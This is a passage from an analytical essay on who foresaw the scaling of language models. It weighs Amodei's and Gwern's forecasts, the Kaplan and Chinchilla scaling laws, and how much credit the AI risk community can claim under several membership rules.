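Amodei's best claim to a forecast is a document he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In early 2026 he described it to Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*. The document held that clever new methods matter very little, and that progress depends on a few things, of which he thought he had listed seven:

- the amount of computation
- the amount of data
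- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a goal that can keep driving improvement at any scale, such as predicting text or winning a game
- two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable.

This is close to the strong version of the scaling hypothesis, though Amodei meant it to cover games and robots as well as language.

The date is slightly uncertain because Amodei said 2017 but also said that GPT-1 had just come out, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. Either date is well before GPT-3. More importantly, he was summarising a private document from memory, when he already knew how things had turned out. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* takes his account at face value. Gwern had singled out the "big blob of compute" in 2023 as the part of Amodei's thinking that had aged well, so the idea wasn't new in 2026.

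Amodei's public work from the time also supports him. In "AI and Compute" (2018), he and Danny Hernandez calculated that the computation used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012. They argued that if the trend continued, people should prepare for systems far beyond those of the day. The trend alone wasn't evidence that the extra computation was producing intelligence, because companies might have been spending more for smaller and smaller gains.

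GPT-1 gave Amodei a reason to think otherwise. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, yet with a little further training it could perform many other language tasks. He told Patel that this put it "halfway to everywhere". GPT-2 impressed him further because it could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, although nobody had trained it to do so. He thought the important change was the broader training text, which came from pages across the web instead of GPT-1's narrow collection of fiction.

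Amodei recalled in 2026 that when he saw the scaling of language models in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that it would lead to very powerful AI. He considered this much more likely than other people did.

He was nevertheless willing to stake a great deal of OpenAI's computing power on it. In the journalist Karen Hao's account, which henryaj quotes, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them for a single language model. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some argued for growing the models more gradually. He insisted, with the support of other leaders, and the result was GPT-3. This was the most direct bet on the strong version that any of the four men is known to have made.

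### The scaling law

By the time GPT-3 appeared, Amodei and his colleagues had a formula to guide the bet. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which he co-wrote with Jared Kaplan and others in January 2020, showed that a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as its size, data and computation grow. For GPT-3 and its smaller siblings, the curve was:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

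C is again the training computation in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts at only twice the estimate for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. The formula gives a loss of about 1.73 for that amount and about 1.24 for a thousand times as much.

The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the next piece of text, on average. A loss of 1.73 corresponds to about the same uncertainty as a choice between five or six equally likely continuations (e^1.73 ≈ 5.6), and a loss of 1.24 to a choice between three or four (e^1.24 ≈ 3.5).

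Because the exponent is small, halving the loss would take 2^(1/0.048), or nearly two million, times as much computation. But the curve is very regular, so a developer can train several small models, draw a line through their results, and estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it.

Researchers have since revised the law in two ways, the first of which concerns how to divide computation between model size and training text. Kaplan and his colleagues recommended that, with ten times as much computation, developers should make a model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. It outperformed DeepMind's Gopher, which had four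 times as many parameters and used about the same computation. The finding also meant that GPT-3 had been much too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

The second revision adds a floor to the formula. Without one, the predicted loss would approach zero with enough computation, which is impossible because nobody can predict perfectly what another person will write next. Kaplan and his colleagues knew that the trend had to break down somewhere, and very roughly estimated that this would happen at 10,000 petaflop/s-days, not far beyond GPT-3. Hoffmann's team fitted a curve with a floor of about 1.69 for their own collection of text. Kaplan's team used a different collection, so the losses aren't exactly comparable, but the 1.24 in the example is probably best read as an illustration of the old formula rather than a forecast of a real model.

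Amodei's central claim still held after both revisions, since larger models trained on more data did keep improving. His team was wrong about how best to use a given amount of computation.

### What the law didn't predict

The scaling law predicts only the loss. Amodei doesn't claim to have foreseen where GPT-3's abilities would appear, and Gwern knew of nobody who had. Amodei told Patel that the loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that abilities such as arithmetic or programming can appear abruptly. He compared this to the weather, where averages are much easier to predict than a particular day.

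Some of the abruptness with which abilities appear may come from how people measure them. Amodei described models whose chance of answering a sum correctly rose from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand and then one in a thousand. A test that counted only correct answers would show almost no progress over that range. A researcher who tracked the probabilities might see the ability coming, but would first have to know which ability to look for.

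The scaling law also didn't determine what Amodei should do after GPT-3. He admitted to Patel that he "was not prescient" about this. He thought GPT-3 had already captured the essence of language, and wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than continuing to enlarge the model. Scaling then went further than he had expected. He had also once expected AI to pass quickly through the range of human ability, but found that models reached human level at different times in different skills.

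His more recent forecasts are bolder. In 2026 he told Patel that he was 90% confident of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He also defended an earlier prediction that AI would soon write 90% of lines of code, saying that this had come true at Anthropic and for many of its customers. But he called this a very weak test of progress, and complained that people had taken him to mean companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. These forecasts came long after GPT-3, so they aren't further evidence that he foresaw it.

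### Which came first

Amodei was talking to people worried about AI risk before he saw any evidence for scaling, but the 2013 transcript is good evidence that those conversations didn't give him the idea. It dates from a year before he went to Baidu, so hindsight can't have shaped what he said. He discussed neural networks as possible components of an AI, but didn't suggest that making them larger would produce general intelligence. If anyone at MIRI had given him the idea, the meeting would have been a natural place for it to come up, but Yudkowsky thought neural networks had lost out to other approaches.

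Amodei's later recollections are consistent with this. He credits AlexNet, the speech experiments and Sutskever. He mentions unprompted that he had read Yudkowsky, but only to explain that he had thought AI was too far away to pursue.

The community may have influenced Amodei's next step, from speech recognition to general intelligence. Plenty of engineers saw networks improve with more data without extending the idea to general intelligence. When Patel asked why he had done so, Amodei said that he didn't know and that it might have been random. Someone who had spent a day in 2013 discussing superintelligence would probably find it easier to ask whether a pattern in speech recognition might lead there. But most people in those discussions didn't conclude that it might, and Sutskever reached that conclusion without being known to have taken part in them.

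Concern about safety may also have given Amodei a reason to want larger models. Teaching a machine human preferences in ordinary language requires a machine that understands ordinary language, and in 2017 none understood it well. Safety would then have been a motive for building GPT-3, but not a reason to believe it would work.

Dario Amodei's connection with effective altruism is easier to establish than its effect on him. henryaj describes him as an early effective altruist but gives no date, which MIRI's 2013 write-up supplies. Anthropic's leaders have since kept their distance from the label. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. This gives the company a reason to play down the connection now, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from 2013. Many effective altruists at that time cared mainly about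 global poverty, so the label alone wouldn't show that he feared AI.

### Where the rules place him

If Amodei's bet was his move to Baidu in 2014, it is doubtful whether he meets the strict rule. He had taken part in a long strategy discussion that MIRI published, but as a guest who spent most of it disagreeing. This could generously be counted as work within the AI risk community, though it is more natural to say that he knew the community than that he worked in it. He fails the prior-concern rule for this bet, because accepting that a paperclip maximiser is possible isn't the same as fearing one.

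By the time Amodei wrote the "Big Blob" document, he had a much stronger connection. He had written about safety with Christiano and Steinhardt, which is enough for the strict rule unless only MIRI and its immediate circle count. He probably passes the prior-concern rule too, though "Concrete Problems" is mainly about accidents, and jefftk's clearer description of him as worried about AI risk dates from July 2017, which may be shortly before or after he wrote the document.

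Amodei passes both rules for GPT-3. According to Microsoft, he had led safety research at OpenAI and advised the Open Philanthropy Project, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, on the effects of machine learning on society. He also passes the ever-concerned rule, most recently with "The Adolescence of Technology", his January 2026 essay on the risks of powerful AI.

GPT-3 is therefore the AI risk community's best claim to some credit for the success of scaling. Amodei, a member of that community, pushed for the largest bet on the strong version of the scaling hypothesis while many of his colleagues doubted it. However, he had learned to trust scaling through his work at Baidu.

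## Gwern's 2020 essay on the scaling hypothesis

Gwern had no part in building GPT-3. He read OpenAI's paper when it came out in May 2020, and one chart near the front convinced him that scaling worked. He then saw people on Twitter complaining that the model didn't even beat the best existing systems. "That made me so angry I had to write all this up," he told Patel in August 2024, according to the transcript on his site, *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*.

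Because Gwern keeps revising his work, the current version of *The Scaling Hypothesis* mixes text from several years. In *About This Website* he describes his ideal as essays "which improve over time". He dated some of his additions, including notes from October 2020, December 2020 and October 2025. An appendix on how AI models come to behave like agents must date from 2022 or later, since it discusses SayCan, a Google robot project from that year. The central claim was in the essay by July 2021, when Shah (2021), in *[AN #156]: the Scaling Hypothesis* summarised it in nearly the same words. The most important forecasts are in passages that describe GPT-3 as new and 2020 as the present.

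### The argument

Gwern begins with the scaling curve that OpenAI's smaller models had followed. GPT-3 was so much larger than GPT-2 that it might well have fallen short of the curve, but it didn't. It was also much better than GPT-2 at learning a new task from a few examples, which researchers call meta-learning.

To explain why lower error should bring new abilities, Gwern argues that a network which already knows spelling and common phrases can only improve by learning how the world works. One of his examples shows how small such improvements can look. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that doesn't connect names with gender has to guess between "he" and "she". An even guess costs it one bit, which a better model would save. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, the saving is tiny:

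1 bit / 73 characters ≈ 0.014 bits per character

Any reader would notice a wrong pronoun, but learning to choose the right one hardly changes a model's average error. Gwern concluded that the last small reductions in error are the most valuable because they come from the passages that require the most thought.

A network might instead reduce its error by memorising. Gwern thought this would work at first but would eventually take up too much of the network's capacity. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would occupy. But there are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, and text from the internet includes sums of every size. With enough examples, the general method becomes the simplest way to predict them all. He pointed to a similar change in programs that learn video games. When researchers trained them on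 hundreds of levels, the programs learned each level separately and got worse at others. With thousands of levels, they began to cope with ones they had never seen.

He therefore expected larger models to gain new abilities, but he couldn't say which. When he asked what another large drop in error would bring, he answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody who did. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, object to this kind of claim. They accept that experiments could refute the prediction that error falls as computation grows. But they argue that unless someone specifies which new abilities will emerge, or when, nothing can refute the prediction that some will. The objection is sound about timing, but if models a hundred times larger than GPT-3 had done nothing that it couldn't, Gwern would have been wrong.

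### His admission of error

Gwern writes of the people who had believed in scaling all along, "I was wrong and they were right". He had guessed that GPT-3 would have about 100 billion parameters, and he thought the scaling curves had already started to bend, which might make it hard to justify going further. GPT-3 had 75% more parameters than he guessed, and the curve hadn't bent.

In the essay, Gwern therefore endorses scaling up to GPT-3, though he had been changing his mind for years. He told Patel that between about 2005 and 2010 he had expected AGI well after 2050, and that after AlexNet appeared his estimate fell by about two years every year. This roughly fits the 2028 date he was using for his personal plans in 2024, since an estimate falling at that rate for twelve years would have started at 2052.

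One document, a draft for Gwern's 2019 newsletter, *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, suggests that he took scaling seriously before GPT-3. In the draft, which survives as a copy on a public wiki, he describes coming to see "a nontrivial possibility" that deep learning, combined with reinforcement learning, would keep scaling to human-level abilities. This is better than dismissing the idea, but a claim this weak would have been consistent with almost any outcome.

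The draft also explains why sensible people overlooked neural networks for so long. While computers are weak, methods with human knowledge built in perform better, so researchers neglect neural networks and nobody runs the many failed experiments needed to learn how to make them work. *The Scaling Hypothesis* includes an example from Peter Norvig, who built a network with fellow students around 1981 after hearing Hinton speak. On their first real problem, it ran overnight and for another day without settling on an answer, and they gave up. Gwern estimates that a graphics chip from 2020 could have done the calculation in about a thousandth of a second.

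This explanation is persuasive, but it is also generous to Gwern. His doubts were reasonable if nobody could have proved the believers right in advance. Yet Moravec and Legg had reached better conclusions from evidence that was also available to him.

### The case for giving him credit

Gwern's essay was also a forecast, because GPT-3 hadn't settled whether much larger models would keep improving. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he recalls that most people had called GPT-3 disappointing and thought training such a large model for modestly better test scores was a colossal waste. He may have exaggerated, since he was describing his opponents, but some LessWrong readers had doubts too. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* names Gwern among the enthusiasts, but predicts that larger models would not be "smart" in any way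 that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, wasn't already. They would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but little would come of it.

Both writers had seen GPT-3, so neither gets credit for foreseeing it. But they disagreed about what would follow, and later models have solved mathematical and programming problems that were far too hard for GPT-3. Gwern was right about this when many informed people were not.

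In *Gwern Branwen*, Patel introduces Gwern as one of the first people to foresee the scaling of language models. This description is fair for the years after GPT-3, but by Gwern's own account it doesn't apply to GPT-3 itself.

### How his claims of 2020 turned out

Gwern's predictions about the technology were more accurate than his predictions about the companies. His main claim, that larger models would keep improving, was correct. He also guessed from the graphs that models would master many tests of common sense by the time they had 10 trillion parameters. WinoGrande, for example, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to when the grammar is ambiguous. Later models did well on such tests with far fewer parameters, partly because the Chinchilla result had persuaded developers to train on more text.

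Size alone did not produce all the progress since 2020. Developers also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, so the record is not a clean test of the effect of size. This doesn't count against Gwern, who had adopted the computer scientist Yann LeCun's comparison of AI to a cake, in which learning from raw data is the cake and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top.

Gwern was also right that budgets would grow enormously. Many researchers already considered the $5 million or so spent on GPT-3 extravagant. He thought developers would build models with trillions of parameters, costing perhaps $10 million to $100 million. Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are investing in AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Matthews, go far beyond anything Gwern forecast.

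In a footnote, Gwern estimated that a model would need about 2.2 million times the computation used for GPT-3 to predict text as well as a person does. If the largest training runs kept doubling in size every 3.4 months, developers would reach that level in 2027. He called the extrapolation irresponsible and noted that most people expected the trend to break down, as it did. Matching humans at predicting text turned out to be a poor guide to when models would match them at useful work. The largest training runs of 2026 are still far below his figure, yet AI models outperform most people at many written tasks.

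His forecasts about Google and DeepMind were much less accurate. He wrote that they had the hardware, money and people but no vision, and that they were too hidebound to admit their mistake and try to overtake OpenAI "until it's too late". This may have described them well in 2020, but he acknowledged that both had made scaling a priority by May 2022. Google is still one of the leading developers in 2026. He had also dismissed Facebook's AI laboratory as irrelevant and uninterested, but in 2022 it released a counterpart to GPT-3.

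Gwern was most clearly wrong about competition between developers. In his introduction he called it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophies because of GPT-3, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". Several organisations had changed course within two years, and a race followed. Partly in his defence, the competition became frantic only after the release of another product, ChatGPT, in November 2022.

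In 2020 Gwern thought an arms race was unlikely, but later editing makes this mistake easy to miss. In the main text, he asks whether GPT-3 will start an arms race that leads to much larger models, trained on video and robotics as well as text, at the centre of agents that plan and write code. He added the answer beside the question, "Roughly, yes", on 19 October 2025.

### The forecasts of 2022

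Gwern posted his follow-up on Reddit for the second anniversary of GPT-3. He called it quick and hasty, and looked ahead mainly to 2023 and 2024. Other people were already extending the same curves when he wrote it, so the post adds little to his claim to have foreseen scaling, but it is a useful test of his judgement. He later added notes grading some of the forecasts.

| Forecast in May 2022 | Outcome |
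|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Wrong, as Gwern acknowledges |
| Spending $10 million on a training run will become increasingly ordinary | Right |
| Somebody will get round to generating music | Right: Suno and Udio did |
| The largest image models will stop falling for pictures altered to fool them | Not yet proven, according to Gwern |
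| DeepMind will enlarge Gato | Google turned to building Gemini instead |
| Self-driving cars will make no major progress | Doubtful: Waymo began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2023 |
| Mathematics may be the next surprise | Good guess: DeepMind's programs reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |

Gwern calls the first of these his most important wrong prediction. He thinks ChatGPT's success surprised everyone, including OpenAI, so he doesn't feel bad about missing it. But in 2020 he also underestimated how quickly large companies would react to a competitor's success. He has not added a verdict on self-driving cars. He also called China "overrated probably", which looks doubtful after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, in January 2025.

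### His ties to the AI risk community

Gwern worked for MIRI as a freelancer. On his biographical page, *About Gwern*, he gives the dates as 2012 to 2013 and describes himself as a research assistant who mainly read up on subjects and made notes for other people's work. One of his first tasks was to find citations for "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the possibility that AI would rapidly improve itself. Another task was to look into software that MIRI could use to monitor its freelancers. In 2012 he also worked for the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that grew out of MIRI.

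Gwern also wrote for LessWrong, on subjects from statistics to cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them). He lists several disagreements with MIRI and LessWrong, including one over the interpretation of quantum mechanics, but none about whether AI is dangerous. He thinks outsiders greatly overestimate how alike their members' views are.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern discusses AI risk mostly by attacking the experts who played it down. He argues that GPT-3 had shown AI researchers to have no coherent model of how AI progresses. In his view their main concerns were to calm the public and remain respectable, so they would say the same things about AI risk whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. He concludes that their comments are "meaningless". The reasoning is valid if the premise is right. Suppose experts had a 90% chance of offering reassurance if AI was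 dangerous, and also a 90% chance if it was safe. Hearing them offer it would then multiply the odds of safety by one:

0.90 / 0.90 = 1

But the premise is too sweeping. Hinton and Bengio changed their public positions in 2023, so at least some leading researchers' statements did depend on the evidence. Even if the experts' reassurances were uninformative, that wouldn't be evidence of danger.

Gwern also repeats the warning, from a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky, that "there is no fire alarm" for AGI, meaning that no single event will make everyone agree it is time to worry. Gwern compares the experts' tone with that of a 1940 *Scientific American* article, published five years before Hiroshima, that told readers not to lose sleep over the atomic bomb.

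### Which rules admit him

Gwern meets the strict rule more clearly than the other three. Seven years before he wrote the essay, he had worked for MIRI, whereas Amodei had only joined its discussions as a guest and Legg had avoided close involvement with it.

The prior-concern rule is slightly less clear, because helping with a paper on AI risk isn't the same as voicing fear. But Gwern's "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) argues against relying on a popular safeguard, which was to build AIs that only give people information. He thought AIs that could act for themselves would be more useful and would win out. He very probably passes. He also passes the ever-concerned rule, and in 2022 he published a short story about an AI takeover.

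However, Gwern has the weakest claim of the four to have foreseen GPT-3. He told Patel that he had followed Legg's blog as part of his interest in "transhumanism and LessWrong and AI risk". The AI risk community had thus helped introduce him to Legg's forecast about ten years before GPT-3, but he was still very sceptical. His forecast that scaling would continue after GPT-3 was good, but Amodei and Sutskever were already betting on that at OpenAI, and he drew much of his evidence from papers they had co-written.

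## How the count changes with the membership rule

We can score a community's record on foreseeing scaling in two ways. Let F be the set of people who foresaw scaling and M the set of the community's members. F ∩ M is the set of members who foresaw scaling, and the vertical bars below mean the number of people in a set.

share of credit = |F ∩ M| / |F|

hit rate = |F ∩ M| / |M|

A historian tracing where the foresight came from needs the share of credit, while someone deciding whether to believe the next prediction of a community member they have just met needs the hit rate. The two figures can differ greatly. If a town of 100,000 people has produced three of a country's five best chess players, its share is 60%, but only 0.003% of its people are among the five.

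### Gwern's five under the three rules

The only ready-made version of F is the list in *The Scaling Hypothesis*: Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei. Gwern compiled it with hindsight but doesn't seem to have been trying to flatter the AI risk community, since he left out Yudkowsky, Bostrom and himself.

Moravec and Schmidhuber both fail the prior-concern and ever-concerned rules, which require fear of a catastrophe. Moravec wrote about machines displacing humanity long before the Singularity Institute existed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected intelligent robots to outcompete biological humans, but he thought of them as our descendants and rather looked forward to it. He would pass both rules if predicting the outcome were enough, regardless of how he felt about it. Schmidhuber has argued publicly for years that people exaggerate the danger. He expects superintelligent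 machines to be more interested in one another than in us, and to leave for space, where most of the resources are. Neither man is known to have worked within the AI risk community. An overlooked early warning from either man would change his row in the table.

| Name | Strict rule | Prior-concern rule | Ever-concerned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | No | No | No |
| Schmidhuber | No | No | No |
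| Sutskever | No | AlexNet: no. Language models: yes | Yes |
| Legg | No, narrowly | 1999 forecast: no. DeepMind: yes | Yes |
| Amodei | Baidu: doubtful. GPT-3: yes | Baidu: no. GPT-3: yes | Yes |

Three of the five rows change depending on which forecast or bet is used, so the share depends on that choice as well as on the membership rule. One option is to judge each man at the time of his earliest forecast or bet. Another is to judge all of them in 2010, because Gwern was asking who could have predicted the next ten years from that point. By then Legg had given his Halloween talk, but no one has found any statement about risk that Sutskever had made, and Amodei was a biophysicist. The last option is to use the latest large bet each man made before GPT-3 came out.

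| When the rule applies | Strict | Prior-concern | Ever-concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest forecast or bet | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 2010 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Latest large bet before GPT-3 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Amodei is a doubtful case and counts as a no in the top left figure. Counting him as a yes would raise that figure to 20%, and also including Legg under the strict rule would raise the bottom left figure to 40%.

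Because the list has only five names, each one changes the share who count as AI risk thinkers by 20 percentage points. Under the prior-concern rule, moving the test to a later date alone raises that share from zero to 60%. Two writers could therefore agree on every fact about these men, yet one could report that AI risk thinkers supplied none of the foresight and the other that they supplied most of it.

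The earlier dates are the better test of the claim that worried people saw deep learning coming, because by 2018 or 2019 each pioneer had seen years of encouraging results. If the question is instead who foresaw that one plain design would keep improving with size, the latest bets are a better test, but then not all five people belong on the list.

### Changing the list

Legg is the obvious candidate for removal. He forecast a date for human-level AI, and he thought in 2009 that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle. Without him, the strict share at the latest bets rises to 25% and the prior-concern share falls to 50%.

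Moravec also forecast dates, which he took from the price of hardware, so anyone who removes Legg for forecasting a date should probably remove Moravec too. Muehlhauser, in a 2016 review of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, reports that Moravec was still extending the trend in 2009. He then expected a computer equal to the brain to cost $1,000 between 2029 and 2039, up to a decade or so later than the 2020s date he had given in 1998. Gwern has also faulted him for paying too little attention to training, which under the scaling hypothesis is where a network's abilities come from.

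Adding Gwern has the opposite effect, because he passes all three rules. But adding him alone favours the AI risk community, because his forecast was about scaling after GPT-3, and a list of people who in the summer of 2020 expected scaling to continue would also have to include much of OpenAI's staff.

| List, judged at the latest large bets | Strict | Prior-concern | Ever-concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
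| Gwern's five | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| With Gwern, judged at his 2020 essay | 2 of 6 (33%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Without Legg | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Without Legg and Moravec | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Only Sutskever and Amodei, who bet on GPT-3 | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

The AI risk community does best in the bottom row, but that row contains only two people, colleagues at the same company, which is too few for the percentage to mean much. Even the full list has fewer independent cases than it seems to, because its five names come from roughly three places. Legg did his doctorate at the institute in Lugano where Schmidhuber was a director, and Amodei says Sutskever helped him see that the pattern he had found in speech was general.

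These shares also don't show that most of the pioneers belonged to two communities at once. Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei were all doing machine learning research when they made their bets, so machine learning has a share of 80%. The AI risk community has a share of 60% under the prior-concern rule. The two shares add up to 140% because three people are counted in both.

One way to avoid this is to split a person's credit equally between the communities he belongs to. Under the prior-concern rule, machine learning gets 50%, the AI risk community 30%, and Moravec, a roboticist who belonged to neither, the remaining 20%. Under the strict rule, the figures are 70%, 10% and 20%. An equal split is arbitrary, and for Amodei it probably gives the AI risk community too much credit, since he learned to trust scaling at Baidu.

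The overlap between the two groups is more informative than the percentages. Everyone on Gwern's list who belonged to the AI risk community was also a machine learning researcher. Gwern is the only person discussed here who belonged to that community without being a machine learning researcher, and he was persuaded of scaling by reading machine learning papers.

The list may also be much too short. Gwern joked that three of the believers in his imagined conference room of 2010 were busy founding DeepMind, which puts Hassabis and Suleyman in the room, although neither is on the list. If the room held fifty people, and only Legg, Sutskever and Amodei had any claim to be AI risk thinkers, the community's share would fall from 60% to 6%. Some of the others may also have been worried about AI, but nobody recorded who they were.

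### Hit rates

We need the size of each community to calculate a hit rate, but neither kept a list of members. LessWrong did survey its readers, and *2011 Survey Results* reports that 1,090 people took part that year. Of these, 165 had no karma (the points readers award one another's posts) and 406 skipped the question about it. The remaining 519 had karma, so they must have posted something.

Both figures are rough. Many people read LessWrong for its essays on reasoning and cared little about AI, while some people who worked on AI risk won't have filled in the survey.

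For machine learning, the natural proxy is attendance at the main neural network conference, then called NIPS and now NeurIPS, which drew something over a thousand people a year around 2011. A more definite figure comes from a later survey. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, recounts how the researcher Katja Grace wrote in 2016 to people who had published at NeurIPS or at ICML, the other leading conference. She got 352 replies, a response rate of 21%, so she must have contacted about 1,700 researchers:

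352 / 0.21 ≈ 1,680

The field had grown by then, so 1,700 is probably too high for 2011.

| Community and proxy | Size | Names counted from Gwern's list | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, all respondents | 1,090 | Amodei | 0.09% |
| LessWrong, known posters | 519 | Amodei | 0.19% |
| LessWrong, known posters | 519 | Amodei, Legg, Sutskever | 0.58% |
| Machine learning authors | 1,700 | Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg | 0.18% |
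| Machine learning authors | 1,700 | The same three and Amodei | 0.24% |

Every rate is below 1%, so knowing only that someone belonged to either community in 2011 gave almost no reason to think that person had foreseen scaling.

The table already favors LessWrong, because its count for the site includes people who weren't members in 2011. None of the five met the strict membership rule that year, so the 2011 hit rate under that rule is zero.

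The difference between the two communities is also too small to mean much. Halving the estimated size of the machine learning community would double its rate, and adding one name to LessWrong's single hit would double LessWrong's. Changing the definition of membership has an even larger effect. If only forty people were working on AI risk in 2011, which is a guess, one hit among them would be 2.5%, more than ten times machine learning's rate. A fair comparison would then also narrow machine learning to the people who worked on neural networks, many of whom were in Gwern's conference room.

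The ever-concerned rule lowers the community's rate by adding many more members. Nearly 7,000 people signed the 2015 open letter on AI research. If half of them feared a catastrophe, three hits in a group that size would be a rate of less than 0.1%.

There is a deeper problem with hit rates. Most of those 519 posters never published a view on how far neural networks would go, and the formula counts their silence as a failure. A doctor who has never said anything about the weather hasn't made a bad weather forecast. It would be fairer to count only the people who committed themselves:

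accuracy = right forecasts / (right forecasts + wrong forecasts)

Suppose 2 people in a community of 500 foresee scaling, 8 say it won't work and the rest say nothing. The hit rate is 0.4% and the accuracy is 20%. Now suppose 4 people in a field of 1,700 foresee scaling and 400 dismiss it in print. The hit rate is 0.24%, not much lower, but the accuracy is only 1%.

Nobody has collected either community's wrong forecasts, so we can't calculate how accurate either one was. Silence is still some evidence that a person didn't hold both views. Anyone who expected large neural networks to become generally intelligent within ten or twenty years, and also feared that AI could kill everyone, would have had a strong reason to say so.

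### The AI risk community's misses

Yudkowsky has the best-documented misses, though part of his record can reasonably be defended. Gwern points out that he never denied neural networks could work, and that his 2008 post gives examples of networks that did. His main objection was that they were black boxes, which would be extremely hard to make safe enough to trust with the future. That objection has held up well, since researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside a large network.

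However, that argument was about what people ought to build, so we can't infer from it what he expected them to succeed in building. He did worse at predicting that. At MIRI's 2013 discussion, a year after AlexNet, he said that neural networks had "lost".

According to Gwern, Yudkowsky has since admitted that he got the timing wrong. In March 2023 Yudkowsky told Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would scale to. He has also credited others with forecasts he missed, naming Hassabis for predicting that deep learning would work at all, and Amodei for predicting that adding more layers would lead to GPT-2 and GPT-3 when it might have petered out.

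Yudkowsky claims that he judged the importance of AGI better than the early effective altruists did, and that he came off better than the economist Robin Hanson in their debate about how suddenly AI would take off. These are his own assessments, but the first is plausible, because he was certainly early in treating AGI as a serious subject. If Yudkowsky, the community's best-known writer, gives the credit for scaling to people who ran laboratories, his admirers shouldn't claim it for him.

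MIRI's research is harder to score because it doesn't necessarily show how the institute expected AGI to be built. MIRI worked mainly on the mathematics of ideal agents. Critics often treat this work as a failed bet on logical AI, but it could have been an attempt to encourage the kind of AI that MIRI hoped people would build. Still, the surviving statements suggest that people at MIRI expected AGI to come from something other than larger neural networks, or at least didn't particularly expect larger networks to produce it.

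This had changed little by 2016, when Muehlhauser, who had run the institute, put "very little weight" on forecasts that extended hardware trends. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the bottleneck. He noted that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain in computing power for some time, yet nobody could build a robot bee that looked after itself in the wild. He also argued that great algorithms can make up for weak hardware and that masses of computation can make up for crude algorithms. The second claim is close to the scaling hypothesis, but he used it as a reason to distrust the trend.

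His own forecast was a 70% chance that AI able to do 95% of human occupations would arrive in 10 to 120 years. He was confident that it wouldn't arrive sooner, and he was right. This careful forecast gave nobody a reason to build larger networks.

Another contributor to the AI risk discussion, writing in the early 2010s, put his median estimate for loosely human-level AI near the end of the century. He said that several of Moravec's hardware-based predictions had already failed. His date could still be right for some demanding definition of human-level AI, but someone who foresaw GPT-3 would not have chosen it.

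The Extropians have a worse record, though mostly on other subjects. They were an online group of libertarian transhumanists in the 1990s whose prominent members included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Maxwell Tabarrok introduced two essays about them in *a double feature on the extropians*. He was constantly surprised by how much of today's debate about AI and existential risk they had already had in 1996. His second essay reviews predictions that seven of them made in 1995 about things like indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids.

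Drexler reportedly did worst of the seven. He expected us to have complete molecular assemblers, uploaded minds, revived cryonics patients and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system by about now. None of this has happened. His defenders reply that if it all happens in the next thirty years, he will only have been wrong by a factor of two. They also point out that in 1986 he predicted a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade, which hardly anyone else expected.

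These examples weaken Matthews's advice to listen when this crowd says things will get strange. The same circle was far too early about nanotechnology and then mostly too late about neural networks. If its members were generally good at timing new technologies, they should have done better on at least one. It would still be unfair to count the examples as failed forecasts about neural networks, since Yudkowsky was a teenager in 1995 and the AI risk community didn't yet exist.

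### The laboratories that won

Legg, Sutskever and Amodei are well known because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded. Others may have believed in large networks just as early but failed to raise money, joined the wrong company or gone to work in finance, and so would be missing from Gwern's list and any other.

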